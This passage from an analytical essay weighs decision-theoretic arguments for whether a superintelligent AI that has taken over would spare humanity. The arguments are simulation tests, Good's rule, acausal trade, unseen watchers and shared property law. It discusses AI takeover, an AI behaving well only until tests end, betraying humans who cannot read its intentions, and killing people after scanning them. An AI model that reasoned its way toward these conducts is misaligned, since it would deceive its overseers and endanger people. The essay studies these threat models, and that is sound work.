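2. It rewrites itself so that neither it nor its successors will harm humans on Earth for at least a billion years.
3. It does this before it is intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation.

Suppose an AI may be in a simulation that tests whether it spares humans. It would get ten planets in the real universe for passing, but if it were not in a simulation, sparing humans would mean giving up one planet, Earth. If s is the probability that it is in such a test, sparing humans gains it 10s − (1 − s) planets on average, which is positive whenever s is above 1/11, or about 9%.

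The third condition matters because an AI may not stay uncertain. The commenter who played the indifferent AI would keep humans around while working out the best strategy, but warned that this would not protect humans for long. An AI that had already bound itself could not take advantage of what it learned later. But it would have to want to bind itself when it had the most to gain by waiting, and the simulators Matolcsi describes would have to exist to punish it for waiting.

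Uncertainty about being in a simulation might also make an AI behave worse. It could conclude that the people around it are not real and that nothing it does to them matters. Another reader of the letter worried that telling AI systems they might be in a simulation would encourage deception, since an AI that expects tests has a reason to behave well only until the tests end.

### Good's rule

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that we treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, a principle that would apply whether or not anyone is watching. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, reports this "Meta-Golden Rule" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He found the idea wonderful but thought it very hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

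One argument for sparing humans starts from the fact that a powerful civilization cannot know that it is the most powerful. In the short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a newly awakened superintelligence negotiates with its own mental model of the oldest superintelligence in the universe. The older one is frightened too. Only one superintelligence can be first, so even the oldest, judging by what it knew when it woke, thinks it is very unlikely to be the first.

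If every civilization is in this position, each must decide how to treat weaker ones without knowing whether a stronger one is making the same decision about it. Suppose a digital civilization thinks there is a 10% chance that a stronger one will someday have the power to destroy it. Suppose also that the two think enough alike that, if it spares humans, the stronger one is one percentage point more likely to spare it. Sparing humans then raises its chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in 1,000, which is far more than the one part in 60 billion it would give up.

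The one-percentage-point figure is the weak part of the argument, because the stronger civilization may have decided long ago, and nothing done to humans now would change its decision. In that case, a civilization that counts only what its actions cause would put the figure at zero. One that treats its own decision as evidence of how similar minds decide would put it higher, but only if it thought the stronger civilization was similar in the relevant way. Humans would like to be spared by superior beings, and many have believed in such beings, yet humans still eat pigs. They get around Good's rule by deciding that it doesn't cover pigs. A digital civilization could likewise decide that the rule doesn't cover humans, though it would then have to hope that no stronger civilization excluded it in the same way.

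Miller and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an AI's descendants. An AI that spreads between the stars will have to rely on distant agents it cannot supervise, because light takes years to reach them. Some of these agents may change and become dangerous to it. The AI will be safer if creations generally spare their creators, and it can help establish that custom by sparing humans. Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, a revised version of the letter, calls this a norm and allows exceptions when there are overriding reasons. The argument has an advantage over Good's because the AI's agents will certainly know what it did to humans. But the AI could probably protect itself better by designing its agents carefully than by setting them a good example.

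### Trade without communication

Good's rule resembles a more precise idea, acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate or affect one another but can predict one another. Suppose two civilizations are in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each could give up 1 unit of value to build something the other would value at 3 units. Ordinarily neither would build it, because it would get nothing in return. But suppose each can work out how the other thinks, and builds only if it predicts that the other will too. If both build, each gains 2 units.

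The predictions don't have to be perfect. If each is right with probability a, a civilization that builds can expect a payoff of 3a − 1, and one that doesn't can expect 3(1 − a), because the other will sometimes build by mistake. Building is better if a is above two-thirds. Neither civilization ever learns whether the other built, so each has to infer it from what it knows about how such minds reason.

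Whether this makes sense is controversial. The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers someone two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. Yet people who take only the second box usually leave richer. Soares favors logical decision theory, under which agents should choose as if their choice also determined what any accurate prediction of them would be. On this view, the person should take only the second box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

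Some people have hoped that a superintelligence that reasons this way would cooperate with humans and leave them a few stars. Soares thinks they have misunderstood the theory. An agent that follows the theory cooperates only when it expects to get more of what it wants. If the predictor filled the second box no matter what, the same agent would take both. So an AI has a reason to keep a bargain with humans only if they would have acted differently had it intended to break the bargain. Humans cannot yet read an AI's mind well enough to detect that intention. They might decide that an AI had a 50% chance of sharing the universe with them and switch it on because those seemed good odds. They would have made the same decision about an AI that intended to betray them, so it loses nothing by doing so.

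Soares adds that anyone who could read an AI that well could probably build one that wanted to treat humans well, and would have no need to bargain. This is persuasive for deals between humans and their own AI. A commenter objected that much of the essay is about whether an AI would hand over half the universe, while the serious claim is that it might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people now alive. Soares does discuss smaller shares, and says an AI could refuse humans even one star system if it became confident enough that they had failed to read it.

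An AI that had just defeated humanity might find better trading partners in the humans of other branches of history. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history is always splitting into branches, and in some of them humans may keep control of their AI systems. Matolcsi's simulations amount to an acausal trade between these humans and AI systems that take over in other branches. The humans promote the goals of AI systems that would have spared humanity, and an AI that has taken over spares humanity because it expects those humans to promote its goals in their branches.

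How much would the successful humans have to pay? Let p be the share of branches in which they succeed, and B the share of their resources that they set aside for payment. Suppose that the AI wants as much as possible of something across all the branches, and that every copy of it decides alike. By sparing humans it gives up g in a fraction 1 − p of branches and gains B in a fraction p, so it should accept if

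B > g(1 − p) / p

The number of simulations does not appear, because running more of them only divides the payment into smaller parts. With g at one part in 60 billion, the formula gives:

| Share of branches in which humans succeed | Payment needed, as a share of all they own |
|---|---|
| 50% | One part in 60 billion |
| 10% | About one part in 7 billion |
| 0.1% | About one part in 60 million |
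| One in a billion | About 1/60 |
| One in 2^75 | More than they have |

The last row comes from Soares's reply to an earlier version of the idea, which Matolcsi quotes. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches, because the outcome may already be almost settled and we don't know which way. If success required 75 lucky coin tosses, Soares reckoned, the survivors would struggle to secure even one star for the losers. Matolcsi answers that the relevant share includes any human civilization roughly like ours, such as those that branched off 200 years ago, some of which would surely have been better prepared.

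Soares also objected that the survivors would not know what to offer, since one AI might want paper clips and another giant gold obelisks. But if the survivors simulate a thousand kinds of AI, each kind gets only a thousandth of the offer and is responsible for only about a thousandth of the takeovers, so the bargain is as good as before. The survivors also would not need to know what a simulated AI wanted, because it could use its planets as it liked.

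It is less clear that the survivors would want to give up planets. They could use the same planets for happy lives of their own, which Soares considers a more efficient way of doing good. Matolcsi concedes that it is a bad trade for anyone who only wants to maximize total happiness. But most people do not think like that. They want their children to live, and many would accept a slightly smaller future in the branches where humanity does well to save people in the branches where it does badly. Matolcsi's offer favors a human reserve on Earth. He says he would give ten planets to an AI that left everyone alone there, but only two to one that kept a small free population or killed everyone and ran them as uploads.

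An AI hoping for payment from aliens might not need to leave humans any territory. Soares thinks an AI could scan people's brains before killing them and keep the scans in case it later met someone who wanted to buy them. Friendly aliens might then give the copies somewhere to live.

Finally, a digital civilization may not reason about such trades at all. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a decision method can be the best by its own standard without helping anyone acquire resources. The AI systems that win power might be the ones that never thought about other branches. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might refuse to trade a real planet for ten hypothetical ones, and that an AI rushing to take over could kill a great many people, whatever it intended to do afterward.

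### Watchers with opposite wishes

Nobody knows what aliens, simulators or trading partners want. Matolcsi lists this uncertainty among the ways his plan could fail. If too many kinds of simulators are possible, an AI may decide that it cannot please them all and do as it likes.

The inequality can include them. Let q be the chance that watchers punish a civilization for taking what humans have, and r the chance that they punish it for holding back. If either punishment brings a loss of L, restraint pays when

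(q − r)L > g

Suppose that the civilization would lose everything it owned, so L is 1, and that g is again one part in 60 billion. If watchers only ever punish taking, a chance of one in a million is about 60,000 times what restraint requires. The table adds watchers of the opposite kind:

| Chance that watchers punish taking | Chance that watchers punish restraint | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
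| 1 in a million | None | Hold back |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 in a million | Hold back |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Take |
| 1 in a million | 1.001 in a million | Take |

When the prize was one star system out of a thousand, its value could decide whether the civilization spared humans. Here the prize is so small that it matters only when the two chances are almost exactly equal. Otherwise, the decision depends on which kind of watcher the civilization thinks is slightly more likely. Because g is so small, a difference of a tenth of a percent in the wrong direction would be enough for the civilization not to spare humans, even though a small g had looked favorable to them.

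The two chances may not be equal. Korhonen's witnesses fear anyone willing to attack the harmless, which is a reason to think that punishment for taking is more likely. Bostrom's many runaway AI systems count against this, as do hunters in a dark forest, who want every potential rival dead. Human survival would matter very little in this calculation if the watchers had never heard of Earth, and most imaginable watchers would probably have no opinion about humans. An estimate might favor sparing humans, but it would be fragile, and a superintelligence might know something that reversed it.

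Doubt about what the watchers want does favor waiting. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI should preserve humans because it will know much more later, and bringing them back might take more resources than keeping them. A civilization that spares humans can still kill them if it discovers that the watchers want them dead, but it cannot fully undo killing them. If it is equally likely to discover that the watchers want humans alive or dead, waiting lets it make the right choice every time, while killing humans now is right only half the time. This breaks the tie in the third row of the table, unless the watchers also punish delay. But it protects humans only until the civilization has learned what it can, and an AI that had stored enough scans and genetic data might think it could recreate humans later and didn't need to keep them alive.

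A digital civilization might also refuse to act on such small probabilities. One reader of the letter to a superintelligence thought its arguments were a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts a concession by mentioning a tiny chance of an enormous loss. An agent that always gave in to such threats would be easy to exploit. If a civilization ignored every chance below one in a million, the possibility of unseen watchers would restrain it only if it thought they were at least that likely to exist. The same reader feared that the letter, if it worked, might persuade an AI to keep people alive without making their lives worth living.

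### A law that covers both

Other digital minds are much more plausible than distant watchers. If a digital civilization has many members, they will need rules against taking one another's property. The economist Robin Hanson thinks the same rules could protect humans. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares people in a world of far more capable robots with someone choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so it matters more that their neighbors respect their property than that they share their values. The robots would be so rich that even a modest income from human property should buy a comfortable life.

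Hanson's *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers* explains why robots with no fondness for humans might leave that property alone. With the steps spelled out, the argument is:

1. To rob one group, the others have to coordinate against it.
2. Having done so once, they will find it easier to do again.
3. Each of them must therefore fear that it will be next.
4. A group with many ties to the rest will hear of the plan early, retaliate or suggest a different victim, and its destruction will harm everyone who deals with it.
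5. So each member does better if nobody starts.

The same inequality applies when the punishment comes from a precedent. Suppose that humans own 0.1% of everything and that the digital minds would divide it in proportion to their existing wealth. Each would become about 0.1% richer. A mind that only wanted more resources should refuse if robbing humans would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than about 0.1 percentage points. But if humans still owned half of everything, robbing them would double each mind's wealth, and the precedent would deter a mind only if it raised that chance by more than 50 percentage points. The law would therefore protect humans best once they had become a small part of the economy. Until then, they would have to rely on their own strength, which is presumably why Hanson adds that robots should gain power gradually and respect the law at every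 step.

The strong can also write the law so that it leaves out the weak. In 1823 the United States Supreme Court held that Native Americans could occupy their land but could not sell it to private buyers, while settlers bought and sold the same land under well-developed property law. Few settlers feared that they would lose their own rights next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues more generally that law restrains the strong only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to enforcing it for everyone. Humans are probably safe if that commitment comes from features that any institution or rational agent would have, but they may not be if it comes from human empathy or conformity.

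Digital minds could easily distinguish themselves from biological humans, so robbing humans need not make them fear for their own property. Hanson's best reply would be that digital minds will also differ from one another. Older models will fall behind newer ones, just as humans fell behind the first digital minds. Any mind that expects to be outdated someday has an interest in a law that protects the outdated, and the treatment of humans would be the first test of that law. This argument applies Good's rule to a case where superiors are sure to arrive. It is much weaker for minds that can keep upgrading themselves, and it does not apply to a single AI that controls everything and needs no property law.

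Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that humans have no way to punish a superintelligent AI for breaking its word. This is a good objection to relying on promises made to humans. Hanson's argument relies on what digital minds would do to one another, so it survives this objection as long as there are several of them and none can defeat the rest.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, use game theory to argue that current law leaves humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose bringing AI systems under a shared law, before these systems become very powerful, by giving them the rights corporations already have to make contracts, hold property and sue. An AI that could own property and enforce its contracts would have something to lose in a conflict.

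Trade would strengthen this incentive only while humans had something to sell. Yudkowsky points out that once cars had replaced horses, a horse's work was worth less than its hay, and that a buyer who can get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere has no use for the seller. Human labor may likewise become worth less than what people need to live. Hanson's pensioners could still live on income from land and shares if they owned enough.

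But many people own almost nothing. A law that protected every owner equally would leave them without land or income in a world that no longer needed their labor, and owners could sell the rest of the Earth piece by piece to digital buyers who could outbid any human. Shared law could preserve a human reserve only if people owned some of the territory in common, under rules that stopped any generation from selling it.
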